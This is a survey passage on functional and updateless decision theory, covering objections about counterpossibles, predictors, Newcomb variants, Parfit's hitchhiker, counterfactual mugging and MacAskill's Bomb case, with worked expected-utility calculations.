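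Under modest assumptions, the two readings agree for an agent who is certain that she would still be using the same function whatever it output. Kocurek calls this condition *Counterfactual Robustness*. It might hold for someone who has learned how she decides through years of therapy or brain scans, or for a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended. Kocurek finds it more plausible for artificial agents with access to their own source code, the agents that originally motivated FDT. He therefore concludes that FDT rarely needs counterpossibles when it advises humans, but may need them for artificial agents.

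Kocurek does not think this would be fatal. He thinks the problem is solvable but leaves open which solution is best. Some philosophers evaluate counterpossibles by adding impossible worlds to the standard account. Others add necessary facts to causal graphs, much as FDT does, or treat the speaker as temporarily changing what her words mean. Kocurek is himself a causal decision theorist, and he sets aside whether FDT's advice is right.

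### Schwarz's referee report

A philosophy journal asked Schwarz to review Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. Schwarz published some of his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

One objection starts from how mathematicians reason about impossible suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept that whatever follows from the supposition would be true if the supposition were. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Suppose FDT does not recommend two-boxing. We would then have to say that if it did, the opaque box would be empty, contain a million dollars and contain a round square.

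Schwarz also doubts that the agent's credences remain coherent when she supposes that her function has an output it does not actually have. She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, since she could not calculate anything without it. But some of these elementary truths entail that the function does not have that output. She is then certain of some premises and certain that their conclusion is false, which the laws of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares use a theorem by James Joyce to show that FDT is a form of expected utility theory, but Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

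Kocurek answers this by distinguishing the agent's use of logical words from the theorist's. Suppose an agent imagines that some sentence and its negation are both true. She may be certain of both, in her sense of "not". A theorist describing her can still use "not" in its ordinary sense, in which the probabilities of the sentence and its negation add up to 1. We can think of the agent as trying out a different interpretation of her words. To evaluate a counterpossible, she looks for interpretations that make the "if" clause true and checks whether they also make the rest true.

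Kocurek's account shows that an agent can suppose something impossible without breaking the laws of probability. It is less helpful for deciding how many boxes to take, because some interpretations that make "my function outputs two-boxing" true would also change the forecast and others would not. Kocurek says that agents consider only a few reasonable interpretations out of a vast number, and that his account is not yet complete. FDT needs a reason to count the interpretations that change the forecast as the reasonable ones.

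Schwarz also worries about what else changes when an agent supposes that her decision function has a different output for one problem. The function has an output for every problem she might face, and it is unclear whether the other outputs stay the same. If they don't, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

Other people can also run the same function. In Schwarz's example *Procreation*, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose he values a life without children at 100, a life with them at 40, and never having existed at 0. Let p be the probability that he would not exist if FDT's output were "no children". Having children is worth 40 and not having them is worth 100 × (1 − p), so FDT recommends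 having children if p is above 0.6. But he already exists, and his choice can't affect what his father did.

Schwarz asks why the agent should not suppose that she is *the kind of agent who chooses this act*. That is an ordinary possibility, and supposing it does not change the father's choice. But it would not change a psychological twin's choice either. If I had been a different kind of agent, my twin in the next room would still have been the same, so I would have no reason to cooperate with her. The *de dicto* reading has the same difficulty, and the twins are not among the three cases for which Kocurek defends it. FDT's argument for cooperating requires both twins to compute the same function, and a shared function also produces FDT's advice in *Procreation*.

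### Do rival theories have the same problem?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) complains that without an account of its counterfactuals, FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". Because physics depends on mathematics, he imagines that a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would have radically different laws of nature and perhaps no atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly don't want an agent to imagine such a world when she considers taking both boxes.

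Abram Demski, who works on theories of this family, replied in comments on the critique. He agreed that the difficulty would seem damning if some other theory could avoid it, but he did not think any could. For EDT, he argued that an agent that is a computer program might be able to prove which act it will choose. It would then give every other act a probability of zero, and EDT's formula is undefined for such acts.

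Demski argued that, if physics is ultimately mathematics, supposing a different physical event in CDT means supposing a different mathematical fact. Another commenter objected that one can suppose a sudden change in the state of a physical system and calculate what follows without changing any mathematics. Demski accepted the objection and withdrew the argument.

Like FDT, CDT needs someone to supply its graph, but it has an advantage because Pearl's methods can often discover causal structure. Demski doubts that causal structure is always easier to learn. A robot that repeatedly plays a game against an exact copy of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the copy's moves than that the two machines are causally separate. He also cites *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. But he concedes that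 so far it has produced only something like EDT's conditional probabilities, not the counterfactuals FDT needs.

### Small differences between predictors

Suppose Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. A predictor who knows only the agent's nationality can then do better than chance without representing anything like the agent's algorithm. MacAskill thinks most realistic predictors would be like this, so FDT would usually recommend two-boxing. He objects that the intuition for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

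Demski is willing to accept two-boxing against such weak predictors. He also suggests that the prediction might still depend somewhat on the agent's decision procedure. Perhaps 10 percent of Scots read the same fairy tale as children, and it influenced how they choose. If the agent is one of them, supposing that she chooses differently might mean supposing that the others do too, though a change among 10 percent of Scots may not be enough to alter the forecast.

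MacAskill's discontinuity objection concerns cases between these extremes. Imagine a physical process S, like the lesion in the smoking case, that makes some people inclined to take one box and also puts money in their boxes. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that another agent puts in the money after examining S and working out that it will produce one-boxing. A supporter of FDT will presumably call this a prediction and recommend taking one box. Other cases fall between these two, with agents who only partly understand what they are doing and versions of S that gradually become more like a predictor. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's recommendation.

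Demski replies that every theory of expected utility has points like this. If one act is worth 1 and another 0.999, a very small change can reverse the advice. CDT's advice can also change when a slight adjustment to a coin changes the relative probability of two causal structures.

In Demski's examples, however, the two acts are almost equally good at the point where the advice changes, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. In MacAskill's series, one-boxing jumps from being $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $979,000 better, if the correlation is as strong as it is with a 99 percent accurate predictor.

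A remedy would be to let the dependence vary gradually. In the general version of their formula, Levinstein and Soares average over the graphs that the agent thinks might be correct. If g is her credence in a graph where the forecast depends on her function, then:

U_FDT(one box) − U_FDT(both boxes) = $980,000 × g − $1,000

This difference changes smoothly with g and favours taking one box when g is above about 0.001. Averaging helps an agent who is unsure how the predictor works. But MacAskill's agent could know every physical detail of S and still not know whether to call it a predictor, and averaging helps her only if there is some fact for her to be uncertain about.

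### Whether there is a fact about the algorithm

MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a calculator from a foreign land that shows a minus sign whenever ours would not, and omits it whenever ours would show it. The two calculators run the same algorithm if "−" marks positive numbers in that land, but different algorithms if it means what it does here. Nothing physical distinguishes these descriptions. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm, and therefore what FDT recommends, depends on an arbitrary choice of how to interpret the predictor's symbols.

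The calculators may be less of a problem than he thinks. The foreign calculator's display would differ if the sum had a different answer, whichever way we read the minus sign. Likewise, a predictor who writes "two boxes" for every one-boxer, and interprets her notes accordingly, still fills the boxes correctly. FDT requires her action to depend on the agent's function, and relabelling the outputs does not change that dependence.

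MacAskill's other example is harder to answer. On most accounts of physical computation, almost any complicated system carries out many computations. Part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm. If the agent supposes that the algorithm gives a different output, it would then also have to suppose a different economy, which could change the value of each option for reasons unconnected with the choice. Demski agrees that a good account must avoid this result. But he argues that anyone who thinks consciousness or suffering depends on which computations a brain performs also needs facts about computation, so FDT is not alone in relying on them. He also suggests that logical counterfactuals could be partly subjective, as many people think probabilities are. But if they are, two people with the same evidence about a predictor could follow FDT and rationally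 make opposite choices.

### Where the function goes in Murder Lesion

In Murder Lesion, shooting the despot is worth −30 to the fifth of people who have the lesion and +10 to everyone else. FDT's advice depends on how the graph connects the lesion to the decision function:

| How the lesion and the function are related | Value of outputting "shoot" | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|
| The function's output affects who has the lesion | −16.7 | Do not shoot |
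| The lesion affects the function's output | 10 − 40m, where m is her credence that she has the lesion | Changes with m, as in CDT |
| Neither affects the other, and an urge controls the act with probability y | 2 − 2y | Shoot |

The first relation resembles the one Levinstein and Soares assume for psychopathy, but it is implausible for a physical lesion. They rule out the second on the grounds that a lesion cannot change a function's output, which relies on the *de re* reading. But a lesion could easily influence *which* function a person uses. On the *de dicto* reading, that would bring back the second graph, along with CDT's instability.

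Levinstein and Soares develop the third relation in detail. People with the lesion have an urge to shoot with probability x and an urge to abstain with probability 1 − x. For people without it, these probabilities are reversed. A person's urge controls her act with probability y, and otherwise she follows FDT.

Suppose x is 8/9 and y is 0.9. If FDT outputs "do not shoot", then 80 percent of people with the lesion shoot and 10 percent of people without it do, as in Joyce's original story. The average payoff across the whole population is −4. If FDT outputs "shoot", the people it controls also shoot, and the figures rise to 90 and 20 percent. The additional shooters with the lesion make up 2 percent of the whole population, and those without it make up 8 percent. They raise the average payoff by 0.02 × (−30) + 0.08 × 10 = 0.2, or 2 − 2y, to −3.8. People who shoot still average about −11.2,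 compared with 0 for people who abstain.

But if FDT recommends "shoot", the model no longer quite fits Joyce's story. If everyone who is free to follow FDT shoots, no values of x and y give his frequencies of 80 and 10 percent, since y would have to be 1.1. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that the story can be completed in other ways, which may have different correct answers. A causalist can reply that CDT did not need the extra details.

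### Predictors someone could build

Much of this dispute concerns predictors whose methods nobody has described. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, asks how someone could build a predictor with present technology. His predictor sorts people into categories using ordinary facts, such as birthplace, height and whether they have studied philosophy, and finds out how often people in each category take one box.

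For example, suppose that 80 percent of people belong to a group in which 5 percent take one box, and the other 20 percent belong to a group in which 55 percent do. If the predictor always forecasts the more common choice in each group, she correctly predicts 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. If she also forecasts one-boxing for a random 14 percent of the first group, she correctly predicts 77 percent of each. The expected value under EDT is then $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing, so EDT still recommends one-boxing, unlike CDT.

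To find out how people choose, the predictor would first have to run trials with faked evidence of her accuracy, repeating them until her predictions were as accurate as she claimed. This would be expensive and unethical but possible. The participants must also not know both their own category and the forecasting rule for it. If they did, their choice would tell them nothing more about the box, so according to EDT they should take both boxes.

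Neal thinks two-boxing is clearly right in these cases, and supports this with an *impersonal* Newcomb problem. The predictor makes the same forecast for everyone and puts $1,000,000 in every opaque box if most people in the population would take one box. Participants learn only that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80 or 20 percent. Someone who considers these proportions equally likely, and herself typical, should be 80 percent confident that the majority chooses as she does. Under EDT, one-boxing therefore has an expected value of $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. Yet within any population, everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so people who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more.

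An evidentialist can answer that most one-boxers belong to populations where the boxes are full. Neal attributes this correlation to an unknown common cause, perhaps a shared climate, genes or books. He argues that someone who knew the cause would clearly do better to take both boxes, whatever it was, so she should also take both without knowing it. Arif Ahmed had already objected to this kind of argument on the grounds that her choice is evidence about the box before she learns the cause but not afterwards. She therefore faces two different problems and could rationally choose differently in them.

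Neal poses a dilemma for FDT using a predictor that has no model of anyone's decision function. If FDT therefore recommends two-boxing, its followers end up in the poorer group, and Yudkowsky and Soares lose a major argument for their theory, that it succeeds where CDT fails. If FDT recommends one-boxing, the agent has to suppose that the strangers in the predictor's data would also have chosen differently, which Neal calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

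Levinstein and Soares in effect choose the first answer, since their FDT agent takes both boxes against a predictor who looks only at eye colour. This fits their definition of dependence, but it means they cannot defend one-boxing just by pointing out that one-boxers are richer.

FDT applies most clearly to a predictor who simulates the agent's thoughts, which Neal thinks is the only way to achieve almost perfect accuracy. But he argues that CDT recommends one-boxing there too. He assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation would be conscious, so the agent cannot tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put in the million. If she considers both equally likely, one-boxing is better by:

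0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

On this view, FDT is unnecessary in the case that suits it best, though Neal allows that some simulations may be accurate enough to matter for FDT without being conscious. The calculation also assumes that the simulation cares how much money the real participant gets. If she cares only about her own winnings, she gains nothing by taking one box, and CDT recommends taking both.

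The argument does not make FDT unnecessary for twins who play the prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Each twin knows which person she is, so she should still defect under CDT but cooperate under FDT. Neal agrees that she should defect, because he thinks the prisoner's dilemma resembles his impersonal problem.

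## Choosing a policy before receiving evidence

FDT gives an agent a reason to take one box when she cannot see what the predictor has put inside it. Suppose that she can see inside, and the box holds a million dollars. CDT and EDT now both imply that she should take the other $1,000 as well, because her choice neither changes nor reveals anything about money she can already see. Some theories imply that she should still leave the $1,000, because she should compare whole plans from her position before she saw the boxes and carry out the best one, even if she would now prefer another.

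### The updateless rule

A *policy* assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. "Take one box if the opaque box turns out to be full, and both if it is empty" is a policy. Let P₀ be the credences the agent held before the evidence arrived, and let o be a possible outcome. The value of a policy π is:

EU(π) = Σₒ P₀(o, supposing π) · u(o)

Under the *updateless* rule, the agent finds the policy with the highest value before she observes anything, then does what it prescribes for what she observes. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule in essentially this form and adds that an agent who remembers the best policy never needs to calculate an expected utility again. An ordinary evidentialist or causalist updates P₀ on what she has observed before comparing her acts.

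An updateless agent still responds to evidence. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, illustrates this with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones, drawn without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and more accurate probabilities earn a higher score. The best policy is to say 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, as if she had updated. This is because her answer after a red ball affects her score only if a red ball comes first, and nothing she says affects the order of the balls.

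For an agent with a single choice to make, choosing a policy before receiving evidence and choosing an act afterward can give different results only if what she would do after one observation affects how likely she is to make that observation, or what she gets if she observes something else. Both can happen when a predictor is involved.

### Paying after the benefit has arrived

In *Parfit's hitchhiker*, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 when they arrive. The driver cannot enforce this but can tell with 99 percent accuracy whether the agent would really pay. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000. If the driver is equally accurate about both kinds of people, the two policies are worth:

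EU(pay on arrival) = 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

EU(refuse on arrival) = 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

An updateless agent therefore pays. Under CDT and EDT, an agent who has reached the city keeps her money, since she is already safe. But if she knows in advance that she will reason this way, she cannot honestly say she will pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave her behind.

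The *transparent Newcomb problem* has the same structure. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if he forecasts that the agent would take that box alone *on seeing it full*. With a 99 percent accurate predictor, there are four policies:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
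| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind when the million is there. The predictor has to forecast how she would respond to a full box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) explains that if he instead forecast how many boxes she would take, the policy in the last row would make every forecast wrong.

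Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the driver's help and the full box are each worth $1,000,000, and that the agent gives up $1,000 in both cases. They think people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to how the stories are told, or to the ingratitude of cheating someone who saved their life. That explanation can also count against Yudkowsky and Soares, because if the driver deserves the money because the agent promised it, the intuition that she should pay is about morality and gives little support to leaving the $1,000 box behind. Schwarz thinks taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though people who take only one usually end up far richer.

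Another of their arguments is that an evidentialist should pay to avoid seeing something true and relevant to her choice. She expects $11,000 if she looks at the boxes. If she could wear a blindfold, and the predictor forecast what she would do while wearing it, she would face the original Newcomb problem and expect $990,000. She should therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold, which an updateless agent would not need.

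### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker who pays has already received what she is paying for, but *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes an agent who would get nothing for her money. Omega, who is honest and predicts people's choices accurately, has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so he asks the agent for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he predicted that she would hand over the $100 on tails. She learns all this after the toss, and she will never meet Omega again.

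EU(pay on tails) = 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

EU(refuse on tails) = $0

Before the toss, paying is clearly the better policy. After it, the agent knows that the coin landed tails, so paying loses $100 and gains nothing, because the $10,000 is awarded only on heads. Paying also violates MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, since the agent is certain of the state and of what each act will bring.

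Evidentialists and causalists would both agree to Omega's terms beforehand if they could, but refuse to pay when he asks. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this change of mind *dynamic inconsistency*, which means that an agent rejects a plan she approved earlier, although her values have not changed. An agent who updates can reply that she has learned something important since. Nesov strengthens this reply by stipulating that the coin is deterministic, so that there is practically no parallel world in which it landed heads and someone like her became rich.

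A symmetrical variant is less favourable to updating. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have handed over the $100 had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 for certain. Someone who reasons only about the result she has seen thinks that paying cannot bring her anything, so she keeps her $100 and gains nothing. The variant does not completely isolate the effect of updating, because an evidentialist may think that paying on heads is good evidence that she would have paid on tails.

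### Constrained and resolute agents

Philosophers defended plans of this kind long before anyone used the word "updateless". In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier contrasted *straightforward maximisers, who always choose the act that is best for them*, with *constrained maximisers*, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return. In Hofstadter's game, two constrained maximisers who recognise each other earn $3 each. A straightforward maximiser earns $1 if others recognise her, because they won't cooperate with her. Gauthier argued that if it is rational to have the constrained disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when cheating would benefit the agent more.

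He later limited this claim. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), he held that an agent should carry out a plan only if completing it leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker's plan to pay the driver passes this test, since losing $1,000 is better than dying in the desert. A plan to pay Omega fails it after tails, since the agent would have kept her $100 without the plan. Gauthier's test therefore seems to recommend paying the driver but not Omega, whereas the updateless rule recommends paying both.

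Edward McClennen's *resolute choice*, from his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, concerns an agent who foresees that her preferences among her remaining options will change. A *sophisticated* chooser assumes that she can predict but not control what she will do later, and considers only plans that she would carry out. In the desert, she concludes that she won't pay, so she can't honestly promise to. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and later treats having adopted it as a reason to follow it. McClennen therefore rejects the principle that an agent should evaluate her remaining options as if she had only just arrived at them.

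### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) begins with a case without a predictor. Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces, which are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to her. She loses 10 if she takes infinitely many of them. Taking any one piece makes no difference to whether she takes infinitely many, so she takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had stopped after a hundred pieces, she would have had almost the whole apple and avoided the penalty.

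Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the case, thought it showed only that Eve would benefit from being able to bind herself to a plan. Meacham answers that an Eve who can bind herself has an extra option, so her success does not justify a theory that leads the original Eve to disaster. He compares such a defence to defending CDT in Death in Damascus by giving the traveller a coin whose tosses Death cannot predict.

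Meacham proposes that agents do what they would have bound themselves to do. A *comprehensive strategy* specifies an act for every decision problem, where a problem consists of the agent's credences, utilities and available acts. According to *cohesive decision theory*, the agent should do what the best such strategy, judged by her initial credences and utilities, prescribes for her present problem. Since no stopping point is best for Eve, Meacham lets her choose one that is close enough.

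Unlike Gauthier's and McClennen's proposals, this rule does not require the agent to have made a plan or to have unusual willpower. In counterfactual mugging, someone who first hears of Omega after the coin has landed has no earlier plan to stick to, but paying can still be part of the best comprehensive strategy.

### Dai's updateless decision theory

Dai's theory, now known as *updateless decision theory* (UDT), treats the agent as an algorithm that receives a string of data, including all her memories and perceptions, and returns an output. The world is a program, or one of several possible programs, that runs this algorithm at certain points. The agent considers how the programs would run if her algorithm returned each possible output for the data she has received, and chooses the output with the best expected result. In counterfactual mugging, one part of the program runs her algorithm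 after tails, and another part uses Omega's prediction of it after heads. Returning "pay" affects both parts, so she still takes the heads part into account after seeing tails.

In this first version, the algorithm evaluates its output for one set of data at a time. That can fail when copies of an agent need to coordinate. Suppose one copy sees the number 1 and another sees the number 2, and they win a prize only if one chooses left and the other chooses right. Neither left nor right is a better response to 1 until the response to 2 is fixed. Dai revised the theory in 2010 so that the agent chooses the entire mapping from data to outputs, and McAllister describes this revised version.

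The philosophical versions differ from Dai's in what a policy choice covers. Meacham's basic theory coordinates one person's acts at different times, though in a footnote he sketches a version that assigns a strategy to every possible agent so that different people can coordinate. Dai's agent chooses for every process that runs her algorithm or is logically tied to it, so she cooperates with a twin who runs the same program. Meacham allows either causal or evidential probabilities, and under a causal version of his basic theory she should defect.

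Probabilities also mean something different in UDT. Dai writes that probabilities over possible programs and a utility function can together represent the agent's preferences, if her preferences about each program are independent of what happens in the others. The weight she gives to the heads part of the program may then express how much she *cares* about it. The agent also relies on a "mathematical intuition" to work out what would follow from each output. Dai does not explain how this intuition would work, so UDT has the same gap that FDT has with logical counterfactuals.

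### Two questions and six theories

These proposals answer two separate questions: whether the agent should update on her evidence before she chooses, and what she should treat as varying with her choice. MacDermott and colleagues separate the questions with *mechanised causal graphs*, which contain one node for the agent's act and another for the decision rule that produces it. In Newcomb's problem, the rule influences both the act and the prediction.

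An updateless theory evaluates decision rules without conditioning on what the agent has observed, whereas a theory with updating evaluates acts given that observation. Both changes are necessary. If the agent compares rules *after* conditioning on a full box, the rule of taking both boxes still comes out $1,000 ahead.

To work out what depends on her choice, an agent can treat the choice as evidence, intervene on it in a physical causal graph, or intervene on it in a graph that includes logical dependence. The two kinds of graph give different results in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where two agents run the same source code. Intervening in the physical graph changes only one machine's output, while intervening in the graph with logical dependence changes what the code outputs wherever it runs, and so changes both.

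| Theory | How it scores an option | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act and observation | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervenes on the act, conditions on the observation | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | As CDT, but with logical dependence | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
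| Updateless CDT | Intervenes on the rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | As updateless CDT, but with logical dependence | One box | One box | Cooperate |

By the same reasoning, the three updateless theories recommend paying Omega and the other three recommend refusing.

Updateless CDT takes one box in the original Newcomb problem because the agent's rule causes the prediction. This reasoning assumes the rule was in place before the predictor acted. Meacham observes that a causalist who can bind herself gains nothing by doing so if the predictor made his forecast before she was born. Wolfgang Spohn's causal argument for one-boxing has the same weakness.

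The classification also casts doubt on an objection to EDT. In XOR Blackmail, EDT recommends paying only because the agent has already received the letter. If she chooses her policy in advance, a policy of paying is not evidence against termites and only costs her money. Updateless EDT therefore recommends refusing, so the case is at least as much an objection to updating as to treating acts as evidence. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Updateless EDT relies on observable correlations instead of logical dependence, and they expect the two theories to differ only in questionable cases such as the smoking lesion.

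### Where TDT and FDT belong

*Functional Decision Theory* supports classing FDT as updateless. After seeing a full box, an FDT agent chooses her function's output for the observation "full" by considering everything that might follow from it, including the 1 percent chance that the predictor errs and she sees an empty box. The paper's formula for this case conditions on a full box, but the calculation below it does not. FDT's formula selects one output at a time, as Dai's first version of UDT did. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a version that chooses whole policies and that the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. MacDermott and colleagues put Dai's UDT in the same category as FDT, although Dai intended it to be evidential.

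FDT's answer to counterfactual mugging depends on how much earlier evidence the agent's credences should include, which the formula does not specify. The formula only requires that the current observation be kept separate from those credences. The agent pays if her credences predate the coin toss and refuses if they already take account of tails.

TDT is harder to classify because Yudkowsky never completed its formal procedure. It handles dependence as FDT does, by setting a node for the agent's computation. But it lacks FDT's special treatment of observations, and an agent who updates on tails before setting the node assigns zero probability to receiving the $10,000. TDT is therefore closest to updateful FDT. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists TDT's answer as apparently undefined, but notes that Yudkowsky favoured paying if Omega would return with the same offer.

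### Which earlier standpoint

The updateless rule requires a prior, and the policy it selects can depend heavily on which prior the agent uses. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega and asks for nothing. Let n be the prior probability that the agent will meet No-mega instead of Omega. Paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − n) and refusing is worth $10,000 × n, so refusing is better if n is above about one third. An updateless agent who meets Omega knows that she has not met No-mega, but she may not use this knowledge to disregard No-mega when deciding whether to pay. Other commenters replied that beings who reward paying are just as likely as beings who reward refusing, so they cancel out. This reply holds only if the prior gives both kinds of being equal weight.

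Meacham considers several priors that an agent could use to choose a policy. The agent's actual first credences seem an arbitrary choice, since they may reflect little more than what she happened to believe as an infant. He prefers *ur-priors*, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a single correct set of ur-priors, and if there isn't, two people with the same evidence and values may follow different policies.

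The choice of policy also depends on which credences the agent uses to evaluate it. Meacham describes an evidentialist whose first credences already include what is in both transparent boxes. She never expects taking one box to make her rich, so she would take both even if she could bind herself. A cohesive theory that uses agents' actual first credences implies that she should take both boxes, while someone who learned what was in them a moment ago should take one. Ur-priors remove this discrepancy by setting aside everything either agent knows.

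But an agent cannot set aside everything she knows, because she needs arithmetic to evaluate any policy. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of π and asks for $100 because the digit is odd. If she has calculated the digit, she must choose a policy as if she hadn't, while still using other mathematics. The updateless rule does not specify which mathematical knowledge to set aside.

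### Why the present agent should comply

One objection to cohesive theory is that it is reasonable for an agent to act on what she believes now. Meacham thinks this is hard to turn into an argument, because if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the objection assumes that cohesive theory is false. He thinks the reason to accept a decision rule is that it gives intuitively correct advice, and that cohesive theory does so in cases like Eve's. This defence is weaker for counterfactual mugging, where refusing to pay is at least as intuitive as paying.

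Cohesive theory also gives some advice that Meacham himself calls counterintuitive. For example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The theory still tells her to go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. Meacham's first version of the theory also uses the agent's initial utilities, which would bind her to values she no longer holds. He offers another version that uses her current utilities.

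Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to something in advance, it is also rational to behave as though one had. A causalist can reject this step, as she does in the original Newcomb problem. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends a policy-based version of CDT in which the agent does not condition on some observations. He argues that this becomes an advantage when the agent needs to give other people reliable assurances. That is a good reason for the hitchhiker to pay, since the driver relied on her, but it does not apply to Omega's victim, who has given no one any assurance.

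She needs some other reason to care about what would have happened if the coin had landed heads. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) gives the heads and tails universes equal weight, which makes paying clearly worthwhile. But someone who cares only about what actually happens has no reason to give the heads universe any weight once she has seen tails.

One proposal avoids this dispute by treating the verdicts as commitments. A theory of which commitments are worth making would then be separate from decision theory, which would cover only which choices are rational. CDT and EDT both allow that an agent can gain by binding herself before a predictor examines her. She could therefore make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. When she later pays the driver, she is keeping that commitment and need not believe that paying is the best choice available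 to her in the city.

This makes the updateless verdicts easier to accept, but it assumes that people can bind themselves just by resolving to, and it gives someone who never made the commitment no reason to comply. CDT also supports a narrower commitment than the proposal needs. It favours committing only with respect to predictions that have not yet been made, because the commitment can cause those to be favourable. If the coin landed before the agent had heard of Omega, she would have to honour a commitment that she never made and that would now bring her nothing. Only the updateless rule recommends that, so the proposal still has to explain why she should do what would have been best from an earlier standpoint.

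## Choosing less when the payoffs are certain

Someone who pays Omega $100 after the coin has landed tails takes the smaller payoff even though she knows exactly what each act will bring. This violates a principle that MacAskill calls *Guaranteed Payoffs* in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state of nature she is in, and certain of the utility of each act, should choose the act with the highest utility.

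Guaranteed Payoffs looks like a minimal requirement for a decision theory. The rival theories disagree about which probabilities to use and what to compare an act with. These are disagreements about how to handle uncertainty, and an agent who knows that one envelope holds $5 and another holds $10 faces none. The principle is also weaker than causal dominance. A one-boxer in the original Newcomb problem chooses a dominated act, but she can still accept Guaranteed Payoffs because she usually does not know what is in the opaque box.

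A possible objection is that nobody should be completely certain of anything about the world. MacAskill answers that, on some views of evidence, an agent is certain of whatever her evidence includes. He adds that a similar principle could cover agents who are almost certain.

### Bomb

MacAskill's case against FDT is called *Bomb*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will certainly burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict her choice, and put the bomb in Left only if the prediction was Right. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never again face a choice that anyone has predicted, so she has no reputation to protect.

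CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100, but FDT recommends taking Left. An FDT agent asks, in the words of Yudkowsky and Soares, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" If the output were "Left", the simulation would have chosen Left too, the box would almost certainly be empty, and she would save $100.

This reasoning assumes that the simulation also saw a bomb, but one commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that the story does not specify this. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left. An agent who sees a bomb must then be facing one of the predictor's rare mistakes, and she can take Right without changing the prediction. The note also causes a problem because an agent who reads a prediction can do the opposite, which would make the predictor unreliable.

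*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) repairs the case by making the boxes transparent and having the predictor forecast only what the agent would do *on seeing a bomb in Left*. The predictor need not use a simulation. An agent with the policy "take Left unless I see a bomb" will still have to pay, because the predictor will foresee that the agent would take Right on seeing a bomb, and will therefore put one in Left.

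Let D be how bad it would be to burn to death, in dollars. In the repaired case, with Right still costing $100, the two policies for responding to a bomb are worth:

EU(Left) = −10⁻²⁴ × D

EU(Right) = −$100 × (1 − 10⁻²⁴), or almost exactly −$100

Right is the better policy only if D is more than about $10²⁶. If the agent values her life at $10 million, the risk in the Left policy has an expected cost, in advance, of $10⁻¹⁷. If she rejects Left because no sum makes up for any chance of such a death, she should also refuse to run the slightest risk of fire to save $100.

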